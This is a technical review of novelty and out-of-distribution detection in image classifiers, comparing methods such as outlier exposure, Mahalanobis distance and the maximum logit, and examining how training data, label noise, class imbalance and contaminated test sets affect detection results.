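In tests by Wan and colleagues on ImageNet-200, NPOS did far better than outlier exposure on some novel data and worse on other data. It accepted 16.9% of textures, compared with 41.8% for outlier exposure, and 20.0% of iNaturalist photographs, compared with 28.9%. But it accepted 74.3% of images from the near novel classes of SSB-hard, compared with 64.2% for outlier exposure. Their accuracy figures leave out both VOS and NPOS, so they don't show how either method affects accuracy on known classes.

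### Pretend-novel classes

Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016), in *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, obtain real novel examples from the training set itself:

1. Pretend that about 10% of the known classes are novel, and train a network on the remaining classes only.
2. For every training image, divide the network's highest output by its second highest. The ratio should be large for classes the network knows and smaller for the pretend-novel ones.
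3. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from two numbers, the image's own ratio and the typical ratio of the class that the network assigned to it.
4. Repeat with other choices of pretend-novel classes, so that every class takes a turn.

For a new input, a network trained on all the known classes first predicts a class. Each linear classifier whose network had learned that class then votes "known" or "novel", and the number of "novel" votes measures novelty. The typical ratio in the third step corrects for known classes that look alike. If huskies have a typical ratio of 1.5 because malamutes always score almost as high, a ratio of 1.6 is normal for an input classified as a husky, but it would suggest novelty for a class whose typical ratio is 6.

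The method leaves known-class accuracy unchanged, because the label comes from the network trained on all the classes. It needs no outside data, but it needs many known classes and a separate network for every round. Vinokurov and Weinshall tested it on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, and report that it clearly outperformed nearest neighbours, maximal confidence and two other detectors.

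They also argue that enough votes can make the error as small as desired, as long as novel inputs collect more "novel" votes on average than known ones. Their argument uses a Chernoff bound, which in its standard form requires independent votes, but these votes all concern the same input and come from networks that share most of their training data. A novel image that produces one dominant output in every network would get only "known" votes, however many networks there were.

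Each linear classifier uses only two numbers, so it can memorise little about how the pretend-novel images look. But the pretend-novel classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, so they prepare the classifier better for near OOD inputs than for textures or sensor faults.

### Does the ability to reject transfer?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on outliers learns to reject inputs that resemble those outliers and little else, because the features that separate known inputs from one kind of novelty often fail to separate them from another. They tested this on a network with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an added "other" class trained on cups and skyscrapers. They then showed the network the remaining classes of CIFAR-100 and used a language model to measure how similar each was in meaning to the training classes. The network assigned bottles and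 cans to "other", but failed to do so for classes such as hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to porcupines than to cups.

Two background classes are a poor sample of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues, who defend outlier exposure, in effect recommend using diverse outliers. They trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers, and it then detected emojis and street-view letters as novel, though these look nothing like the photographs. In their other image tasks, they removed any overlap between the outliers and the novel test images, although both could still come from the same larger collection.

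Wan and colleagues used the same outliers for two sets of known classes, which allows a stricter test. The outliers were images from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't overlap with the known classes or the novel test sets. The table compares the FPR95 of outlier exposure with that of VOS, which was trained without outlier images.

| Novel images | CIFAR-10 known: outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 known: VOS | CIFAR-100 known: outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 known: VOS |
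|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 36.7% | 61.6% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.0% | 52.5% | 0.2% | 51.9% |
| MNIST | 24.7% | 35.9% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| House numbers | 1.3% | 31.5% | 51.8% | 47.2% |
| Textures | 12.1% | 46.5% | 55.8% | 62.6% |
| Places365 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

The defenders of outlier exposure are largely right when CIFAR-10 is the known data. Outlier exposure beat VOS on all six novel datasets, including house numbers, which look unlike anything in Tiny ImageNet. But Li and colleagues saw no improvement on MNIST in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, and suggest that handwritten digits differ too much from natural images.

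The objection fits better when CIFAR-100 is the known data. Detection is almost perfect on new classes from the outliers' own collection, but VOS did better on four of the five datasets outside it. The usual average obscures this difference, because 61.3% and 0.2% become a respectable 30.7% for near novel images. An FPR95 of 0.2% is also suspiciously good. Images from one collection tend to have been cropped, resized and compressed in the same way, and the network may have learned to recognise the effects of that processing, as it did with the added noise. These effects would have been less useful for telling outliers from known images if the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, because the CIFAR images were taken from that collection. This may partly explain why Hendrycks and colleagues got a large average gain on CIFAR-100.

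The results for house numbers show most clearly that detection depends on the known classes. The outliers, architecture and novel images were the same, but the network accepted 1.3% of the house numbers with one set of known classes and 51.8% with the other. One likely reason is that a network with 100 known classes is unsure about many known images. The threshold must be low to accept 95% of the known images, so the detector rejects a novel input only if the network's prediction is nearly uniform.

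The architecture matters as well. With CIFAR-100 and the same outliers, the average FPR95 on far novel images was 54.8% for a ResNet-18, 52.3% for a DenseNet and 36.3% for a Wide ResNet.

Even a broad set of outliers may help only slightly. For ImageNet-200, Wan and colleagues used the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers, which are varied and come from the same source as the known classes. The maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network gave an average FPR95 of 54.8% on near novel images and 35.4% on far ones. Outlier exposure lowered these to 52.6% and 35.2%. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers and instead fixes the length of the logit vector in the training loss, reached 25.3% on the far images but did worse than the ordinary network on the near ones.

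## How the data affect detection

Outlier exposure gave very different results with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the number of classes, how similar the classes are and how many images each class has. Finding out which of these differences matters requires an experiment that changes one and keeps the others fixed.

Even when only the data change, it can be hard to tell why the AUROC changes. Swapping the novel images leaves the classifier the same, so any change in the AUROC comes from the images. New training data, however, always produce a new classifier. If the architecture and the training recipe (the loss, augmentation and schedule) stay the same, the data are still responsible, but they may act entirely through the features that the network learns. Many detectors also compute class means or ranges from the training data,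 which gives the data a second way to affect detection.

### The number of known classes

More classes should make detection harder. Some of the classes are likely to look alike, which lowers the maximum probability on known images, and a novel image has more classes it might resemble.

CIFAR-100 can be used to test this because its images have two sets of labels: 100 classes, such as beaver and whale, and 20 groups of five classes, such as aquatic mammals. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with each set of labels. They tested 20 detectors on seven novel datasets, including handwritten digits, satellite images and food, and took the median AUROC. The table shows this median for each detector with the best classifier they found among three architectures.

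| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | CIFAR-100, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.913 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Energy score | 0.913 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.936 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

Merging CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 barely changed the results, with the AUROC moving by less than 0.02 for 16 of the 20 detectors. Even with 20 classes, CIFAR-100 was much harder than CIFAR-10, so the number of classes can't be the main reason for the difference. The content of the classes probably matters more. Merging classes removes some confusion between them but makes each one more varied, as when beavers and whales share a label.

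Choosing the best classifier for each detector may hide differences that would appear with a typical classifier. In 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the same two sets of labels with one architecture at a time. But they compared how detectors ranked within each setting, which doesn't show whether detection got harder overall.

### Images per class

If a class has few training images, they cover little of the variation among its members, and an unusual but genuine member can look novel. The detector also has less data to estimate means, covariances or ranges. The most direct test would be to train on the same classes with, say, 5,000, 500 and 50 images each.

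Humblot-Renaux and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to test how wrong labels affect the detector alone. They computed each detector's statistics from either the full training set, which had some wrong labels, or a small validation set with correct labels. For CIFAR-100, these sets have 500 and about 10 images per class, respectively. The larger set worked better for the Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, even when over 30% of its labels were wrong. Gram matrices did slightly better with the small, clean set. A single mislabelled image can widen one of the ranges this method stores, but it barely changes an average.

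The number of images per class also seemed to influence how extra clusters affected the box scores of Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026), but they compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which differ in other ways too.

### Wrong labels

Training on wrong labels makes a network less confident about known images and more likely to misclassify them. Many detectors can't distinguish misclassified known images from novel ones.

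Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels using data from a project in which three people each relabelled the CIFAR images. For CIFAR-10, a majority vote gives 9% wrong labels, picking one of the three at random gives 17%, and always picking the worst gives 40%. With 9% wrong labels, the median AUROC over all their classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The table again shows the best classifier for each detector.

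| Detector | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Energy score | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Gram matrices | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

Two of the detectors did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%, so differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring columns mean little. All four detectors' scores clearly fall from the first column to the last.

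Part of this fall follows from the lower accuracy. The AUROC over all known images is a weighted average of the AUROC for correctly classified images and the AUROC for misclassified ones, where a is the classifier's accuracy:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

For the maximum probability, the median AUROC on misclassified images was about 0.5, or chance. If the AUROC on correctly classified images is 0.93, the overall AUROC is 0.95 · 0.93 + 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.91 at 95% accuracy but only 0.82 at 75% accuracy, even though the detector does equally well on each kind of image in both cases. Only four detectors, all of which use hidden features, had a median of at least 0.6 on misclassified images: Gram matrices, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. They were also the best four overall, although with 40% of labels wrong, the Mahalanobis distance had lost as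 much AUROC as the maximum probability and was ahead only because it had started higher.

Detection depends on the kind of label errors in the training data, not only on the classifier's accuracy. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues replaced the human errors with the same number of random ones, accuracy was about the same but most detectors did worse. When 17% of the labels were wrong, the energy score's best AUROC was 0.90 with human errors and 0.78 with random ones. People mostly mislabel ambiguous images and confuse similar classes, so the network can stay confident about the rest. Random errors make it less confident about everything. Stopping training at the best validation accuracy helped almost every detector, probably because networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training.

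A 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues partly supports this finding. Among its classifiers with below-normal accuracy, AUROC also rose with accuracy, but most of these classifiers were less accurate because they were trained to resist deliberately altered images. Krumpl and colleagues also object that the label-noise study varied the known data and the architecture together. The comparisons in the table keep the CIFAR-10 images fixed but vary the architecture.

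### Rare classes

In many real datasets, a few classes have most of the images. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 with one trained on a version whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. With the maximum probability as the score, the average AUROC over six novel datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.72. With outlier exposure, it fell from 0.97 to 0.90, or to 0.93 when the ratio was 50.

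In the network trained with outlier exposure, the features of rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with those of novel images, while the features of common classes such as airplanes were separate from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to make low-confidence predictions for classes with few training examples, as it does for novel inputs.

The fall in accuracy, from 93.5% to 72.3%, again accounts for part of the drop in AUROC. If misclassified images score like novel ones and correctly classified images score as before, the formula above predicts an AUROC of 0.78. The measured value was 0.72, so correctly classified images probably also became harder to separate from novel ones.

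The design doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having fewer images. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, so the only way to make it unbalanced was to remove images. If class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next, from 5,000 to 50, about 12,400 of the 50,000 images remain. A balanced set of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from the smaller total.

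A detector can also have a low overall rate of false warnings but a high rate for a rare class. In this example, trucks are the smallest class, at 0.4% of the training data. If inputs in use follow the same proportions, a detector could reject every truck and still accept 99.6% of inputs from known classes.

Standard remedies for class imbalance, such as giving rare classes more weight in the loss, didn't raise the AUROC of outlier exposure. Wang and colleagues raised it slightly, from 0.898 to 0.910, with a contrastive loss that pushes outliers away from the rare classes only. This loss also raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.2%, and fine-tuning a separate copy of some layers on known images increased it further, to 77.1%.

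*MARVEL* (2026) states that inputs from rare classes are often mistaken for novel ones and that methods such as ASH may remove small activations that carry information about rare classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) reports that the uniform target of outlier exposure works poorly with unbalanced data. One likely reason is that the target doesn't match the class frequencies. If 99% of the training images are airplanes and 1% are trucks, a network that can't place an image should give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but outlier exposure trains it to give 0.5 and 0.5.

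### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a network can use the background to predict the label. It can then mistake a boat on water for a waterbird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tests this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. The paper trains ResNet-18s on three versions of the dataset, with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on their usual background. At 50%, the background gives no information about the label. The table shows the FPR95 of the energy score, averaged over four runs.

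| Novel images | 50% usual background | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The networks classified 93.9% of the novel images that had water backgrounds as "waterbird". But even when the background was useless for classification, the detector accepted 60% of the land and water scenes as familiar, perhaps because such backgrounds appeared throughout training.

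The unrelated images give stronger evidence that correlation affects detection than the land and water scenes do. On iSUN, the FPR95 nearly tripled. Results on the land and water scenes varied by about 12 points between runs, so some of the rise from 60% to 74% could be chance. A network that can rely on the background may learn fewer features that distinguish birds from other things.

Detectors that use hidden features rejected far more of the unrelated images, but only slightly more of the land and water scenes. At 70%, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for the maximum probability, and 69.4% of the scenes, compared with 74.7%. Ming and colleagues found a similar gap on photographs of faces, where the known classes were grey and other hair and most of the grey-haired people were men. The networks labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair". These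 tasks have few classes, so they don't show how much such cues harm detection in a network with a thousand classes.

### Training data from one narrow domain

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also trained networks only on clothing, using photographs from shopping websites sorted into 14 classes, and tested them on the same seven novel datasets. With correct labels, the maximum probability did worse on clothing than on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.91. A Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers did slightly better on clothing, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.93.

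One explanation is that clothing photographs share colours, textures and layouts that digits and satellite images lack. Early layers respond to these properties, whereas the output depends on the features that distinguish one kind of garment from another. However, the high figure also depends on the architecture. Detectors that combine several layers worked best on a ResNet-18 and often did worse than chance on the two other architectures.

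Novel classes from inside the domain are much harder to detect. In another experiment, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on half the classes in a collection of bird species or aircraft models. The other half served as novel classes, in three levels of difficulty. Detection got worse as difficulty increased, and wrong training labels pushed the AUROC further towards 0.5. None of the 20 detectors separated misclassified known images well from novel ones.

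### Near and far novel classes

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) uses the example of a classifier for tigers and lions, for which a leopard is near out-of-distribution (OOD) and an automobile is far OOD. The leopard is harder to detect because it has fur, paws and the outline of a big cat, so it activates many of the same features as tigers and lions. Training also doesn't require the network to keep differences that don't help separate tigers from lions.

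Wang and colleagues' networks, trained on unbalanced CIFAR-10, show how detection varies with the novel data when the classifier and score stay the same. With outlier exposure, the AUROC was 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.86 on Tiny ImageNet, 0.90 on Places365, 0.91 on LSUN, 0.93 on textures and 0.95 on house numbers.

A dataset's distance from the training data has to be measured separately from detector performance, because calling a dataset "far" when detectors do well on it makes the explanation circular. Researchers have measured this distance in three main ways.

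Kim and colleagues count a novel class as near if it belongs to the same broader category as a known class. In CIFAR-100, they treated 40 classes as known and the other 60 as near novel classes. For ImageNet, they used the distance between class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Neither method needs a neural network, but meaning and appearance can differ. CIFAR-100 groups dolphins with beavers and sharks with trout, although a dolphin looks more like a shark than a beaver.

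Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, computed the average features of each ImageNet class with a pretrained ResNet-18. They grouped the classes by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until two remained, then took 266 known classes from one and 266 novel classes from the other. The average features of the known classes are therefore far from those of the novel classes, though both sets come from ImageNet.

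**Distances between whole datasets.** Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared datasets using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. One of their four measures is the Fréchet distance, which compares Gaussians fitted to each dataset's features. With a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the result is 3² + 1² = 10. The other three measures are a second distance between distributions, the angle to the nearest known class average, and the similarity to written descriptions of the known classes. They then used an algorithm to sort the datasets into near, middle and far groups.

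By these measures, images of house numbers are at a middle distance from both CIFAR datasets but far from TinyImageNet, so whether a novel dataset is "far" depends on the training dataset. The number of distance groups also affects which detection scores rank best. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for best on far data when the novel datasets were split into near and far. With three groups, one score led at middle distances and two others led on far data.

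Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets in similar orders, except on the measure that uses written descriptions. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP may represent fine distinctions poorly and that its distances may not correspond to where a classifier fails. Li and colleagues' small network confidently labelled dogs as trucks, regardless of how far apart another network would place the two.

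### Novel test sets that contain known classes

ImageNet has a thousand known classes, so it is hard to find photographs that show none of them. *In or Out?* describes a manual check of 400 random images from each of 12 test sets that researchers had used as novel data. Many of the images showed an object from a known class.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
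| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the novel classes overlap with the known ones. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. Other images contain a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or oranges behind a flying fox. Classes that are separate in WordNet can still overlap in their images. "Police dog" and "German shepherd" are separate classes, but most of the "police dog" pictures show German shepherds. SSB-easy was meant to contain more distant classes than SSB-hard, yet it has more images with known objects.

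These images penalise good detectors. A perfect novelty detector that accepts 95% of known images would also accept about 95% of the known objects in Species, which gives an FPR95 of 54% without a single missed novelty. If images with known objects score like ordinary known images, the effect on AUROC is

measured AUROC = (1 − c) · true AUROC + c · 0.5

where c is the share of such images. On SSB-hard, a perfect detector would get only 0.584 · 1 + 0.416 · 0.5 = 0.79. A poor detector loses much less. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 0.54 for the maximum probability, using ImageNet-1K-OOD as the novel data. The formula gives a true value of about 0.56.

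Experiments confirmed that removing images with known objects from the test sets helps the better detector more. For a vision transformer tested on Species, it lowered the FPR95 of the maximum probability by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis distance by 33.2. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination can also favour a weaker classifier. A transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as a missed novelty. A ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole, and its low confidence counted as a success.

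NINCO addresses this with 5,879 manually inspected images in 64 classes. It leaves out doubtful cases such as Sumatran orangutans, because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though the Latin name attached to that class refers only to the Bornean species. Contaminated sets are still in use, however. Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 classifiers includes two of them, SSB-hard and Textures, alongside NINCO.

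### Novel test sets that differ in more than their classes

A novel dataset usually comes from a different source than the known data, so a detector can tell the two apart by differences in camera or compression without detecting that the class is new. Outlier exposure may have done this on Tiny ImageNet. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz raise the same objection to novel images from outside ImageNet, so they took both the known and the novel images in their test from ImageNet.

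ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used in their tests, is a larger attempt to isolate the change of class. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it has 31,807 images from 637 classes, which its makers selected by hand. Such sets are the better test of whether a detector recognises new classes. In practice, though, a new class may well appear with a new camera or new lighting, so a detector that responds to both the class and the conditions can do better than it does on ImageNet-OOD. It will also reject known classes under the new conditions. Testing it on known-class images from the new source, which a novelty detector should accept, would reveal this.

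The selection of images can also favour particular detectors. ImageNet-O is meant to be difficult, so it consists of images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. This puts the maximum probability at a disadvantage, especially on similar networks. A detector that uses other information may therefore beat it on ImageNet-O partly because of how the images were chosen.

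## What supervised training keeps and discards

Ordinary training optimizes a network only to separate its known classes, so input properties that don't help with this can be lost before the last layer. If a novel class differs from the known ones only in these lost properties, its last-layer features will resemble theirs, and no score computed from those features can tell them apart.

Suppose a network has to separate airplanes, cats and trucks. One feature that responds to fur is enough to pick out the cats, because airplanes and trucks have no fur. Adding snout length wouldn't improve the classification. A network that records fur but not snout length gives cats and dogs the same features, yet it classifies the three known classes as well as a network that records both. Training can still produce the network that records both, but the loss doesn't favor it.

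Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached an accuracy of 95%. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats along the two main directions of the feature space. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Having airplanes and trucks among the known images doesn't make the task easier, because the score depends on the distance to the nearest class mean, and the dogs were about as close to a class mean as the known images were.

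### How much do ImageNet features retain?

Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For each network and each of three novel datasets, they trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that separates known from novel images using last-layer features and is trained with the correct labels. They measured its AUROC on held-out images from the same datasets. Even the oracle could not clearly separate known from novel images on the harder datasets, although it was trained on labelled examples of the novel data, which a real detector doesn't have. On ImageNet-OOD, its error (1 minus the AUROC) was above 5% even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

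Li and colleagues call this error irreducible and go too far in concluding that no feature-based method could avoid it. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary. For example, if a single feature is −1 or 1 for known inputs and 0 for novel ones, a linear classifier can only rank inputs from left to right, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest known value separates the two groups perfectly. Flat boundaries work better on real features, which have many dimensions, but the oracle's error still doesn't limit detectors with curved boundaries, such as the Mahalanobis distance, or detectors that use earlier layers.

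The oracle also gives an optimistic result, because it learns from the same dataset it has to detect and can use differences in camera or compression that have nothing to do with the class. Its AUROC is best read as an estimate of what a simple detector could achieve with these features if its designer knew the novel dataset in advance.

### Relevant and irrelevant directions

The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle on the same features. One reason is that it adds up deviations in every direction, including those in which novel inputs look normal. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance of a known input in D dimensions averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). Suppose a novel input adds 30 to the squared distance through a few relevant directions. With 32 dimensions the standard deviation is 8, so the input stands out clearly, but with 768 dimensions it is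 39, so an increase of 30 is within the ordinary variation.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues pooled the known and novel features, found the directions in which they vary most, and kept only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

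But the best directions differed between novel datasets. For the smaller ViT, the 32 directions found with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset and clearly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. An engineer who doesn't know which novel inputs will arrive therefore can't select directions this way. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only known data. On ImageNet-OOD with the ViTs, they gave little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

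A more accurate model of the known features doesn't necessarily detect novel inputs better. Li and colleagues took the Gaussians fitted to a ResNet-50's features and gradually replaced their covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. As the model's description of known images got worse, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Novel inputs don't necessarily deviate most in the directions where known inputs vary least. In Müller and Hein's comparison, however, Mahalanobis++, which uses covariance weighting, did better than nearest neighbours, so the best weighting probably depends on the network as well as on the novel data.

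### The familiarity hypothesis

Simple scores work surprisingly often, given how much supervised training discards. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that one such score, the maximum logit, succeeds mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and only to a small extent by detecting anything new.

Apart from a constant, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the activations:

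z_k = w_k1 h_1 + w_k2 h_2 + …

Suppose the "dog" logit is the sum of three feature activations, one each for muzzles, fur and floppy ears. A dog image with activations of 3, 4 and 2 gets a logit of 9. An airplane image with activations of 0, 1 and 0 gets a logit of 1, even though the network has no feature for wings.

The training loss alone doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Dietterich and Guyer point out that in their networks, the level is fixed by small initial weights and by weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps pulling them towards zero. As a result, the weights of each feature add up to almost zero over all the classes. The average logit is then nearly the same for every input, and the maximum logit measures how far the highest-scoring class is above the average.

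Novel images activated fewer features. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes produced about ten activations above 1 on average, while images of the other four produced about six.

To check that the missing activations concern the object and not its background, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with each object's outline marked. They trained a network on eight classes and treated seven others as novel. In images of the known classes, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. They call a feature that weakens under this blurring a presence feature, because it responds to something present in the object, and one that strengthens an absence feature.

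They then compared each of 857 novel images with the average known image of its predicted class and calculated how much each feature lowered the logit. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights lowered it by 6.2 and absence features with negative weights lowered it by 1.1. The other presence and absence features together lowered it by 0.2. Across all the novel images, presence features with positive weights accounted for almost all the variation in the score.

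The same analysis also explains missed novelties. In the novel images with the highest scores, these features were more active than in an average known image. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to known ones that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. Such cases were common in the PASCAL test, where the AUROC was only 0.67.

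### Testing the hypothesis

If the score measures familiar features, hiding those features in a known object should cause false warnings. Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known images with the original novel ones, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The score thus barely separated blurred known objects from novel ones. Such blurring is a severe form of occlusion, however, and a person might not recognise some of the blurred objects either.

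The hypothesis also implies that training on additional classes improves novelty detection, because it produces more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. A network trained on the ten known classes had an AUROC of 0.757. When they trained it on the remaining 80 classes as well, the AUROC rose to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. Many features became more specialised, responding to a smaller share of the images.

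They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit gives most weight to the features relevant to its class. It did so on all five combinations of known and novel classes they tried. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the harder of two ImageNet tests, the scores were 0.73 and 0.52.

This result is weaker support than the size of the gap suggests, because the plain distance may have failed due to a flaw that normalisation corrects. It tends to accept inputs that activate few features, since their feature vectors are short. In Müller and Hein's tests, the normalised distance did better on average than the energy score, which is close to the maximum logit. Normalisation removes the overall amount of activation, so the pattern of activations must also carry information about novelty.

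### Where the two accounts differ

Li and colleagues argue that detection depends on whether the network has kept the differences between novel and known classes, while Dietterich and Guyer argue that it depends on how strongly the novel input activates the features of the known classes. Under both explanations, the three-class network should miss dogs, because dogs share the features that identify cats. Training on more classes should also help under both, because it forces the network to keep more distinctions and makes its features more specific.

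The two accounts differ on inputs that have little in common with any known class. On the familiarity account, a cat-or-dog classifier should usually give an airplane low logits, even though training never required it to tell airplanes from animals. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect this. AUROCs are generally higher on far novel classes, which supports familiarity as a rule of thumb, but the small network that confidently labelled dogs as trucks shows that the rule can fail. Because that network only had to separate automobiles from trucks, it may have learned features so general that dogs have them too.

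The accounts also have different implications for an image that shows a known object next to a novel one. The known object activates its usual features, so the maximum logit stays high, and Dietterich and Guyer expect a detector that uses this logit to miss the novel object. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. A distance between features could still reveal the novel object if the network has features that respond to it and the distance gives them enough weight.

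### The invisible gorilla effect

Medical images often contain unexpected objects next to what the classifier has to assess, such as ink marks beside a skin lesion. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors pick up these objects more easily when they look like what the classifier is assessing. The name comes from an experiment in which people counted passes between players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

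Their most direct experiment used chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, then added a small square, covering 1% of the image, to test images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.3% as the square went from very bright to very dark. When they trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, the AUROC instead fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright. The squares were the same in both tests, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

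The larger comparison covered 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, with 25 training runs for each. For photographs of skin lesions, Anthony and colleagues compared red ink, which resembles a lesion, with green, purple and black ink. They also compared colour charts (reference cards in the photograph) whose colours were similar or dissimilar to the lesion's. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, they recoloured the charts digitally, and most detectors still did better on the lesion-like colours.

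When the colours went from similar to dissimilar, the AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that use hidden features, but only 1.5 points for those that use the output or the last layer. Separate models, which don't use the classifier, lost 6.8 points on average, though the losses varied widely, so the classifier's features can't be the whole explanation.

Most of these tests involve covariate shift. A lesion beside an ink mark is still benign or malignant, so an ideal novelty detector would accept the image. Only two benchmarks, with photographs of metal nuts and pills, treat ink as a new class of defect. On the nuts, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.71 for similar colours to 0.37 for dissimilar ones, and on the pills it fell from 0.93 to 0.86. Although the training was repeated 25 times, these benchmarks have only 16 and 18 novel images, which may not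 be representative.

Red ink was easier to detect than black ink, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Red ink should activate more of the features that the network uses for lesions, so it should look more familiar and be harder to detect. Black ink may be harder to detect because the network hardly responds to it, so the network's features remain those of an ordinary lesion. In that case, the features would contain little of the information needed to detect the ink.

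Anthony and colleagues suggest instead that the features keep the colour, but in directions where known images also vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. In one layer of a ResNet-18, directions with more variance tended to separate the artefact colours better. The association was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.47, and both explanations may hold to some extent.

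They then used the colour charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour, and removed them. On the ink images, this narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar colours. The choice of directions carried over from one artefact to another, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests, although both artefacts came from skin photographs and varied in colour. The narrower gap doesn't prove that black ink became easier to detect, because removing the directions that separate the colours tends to bring the colours' scores together anyway.

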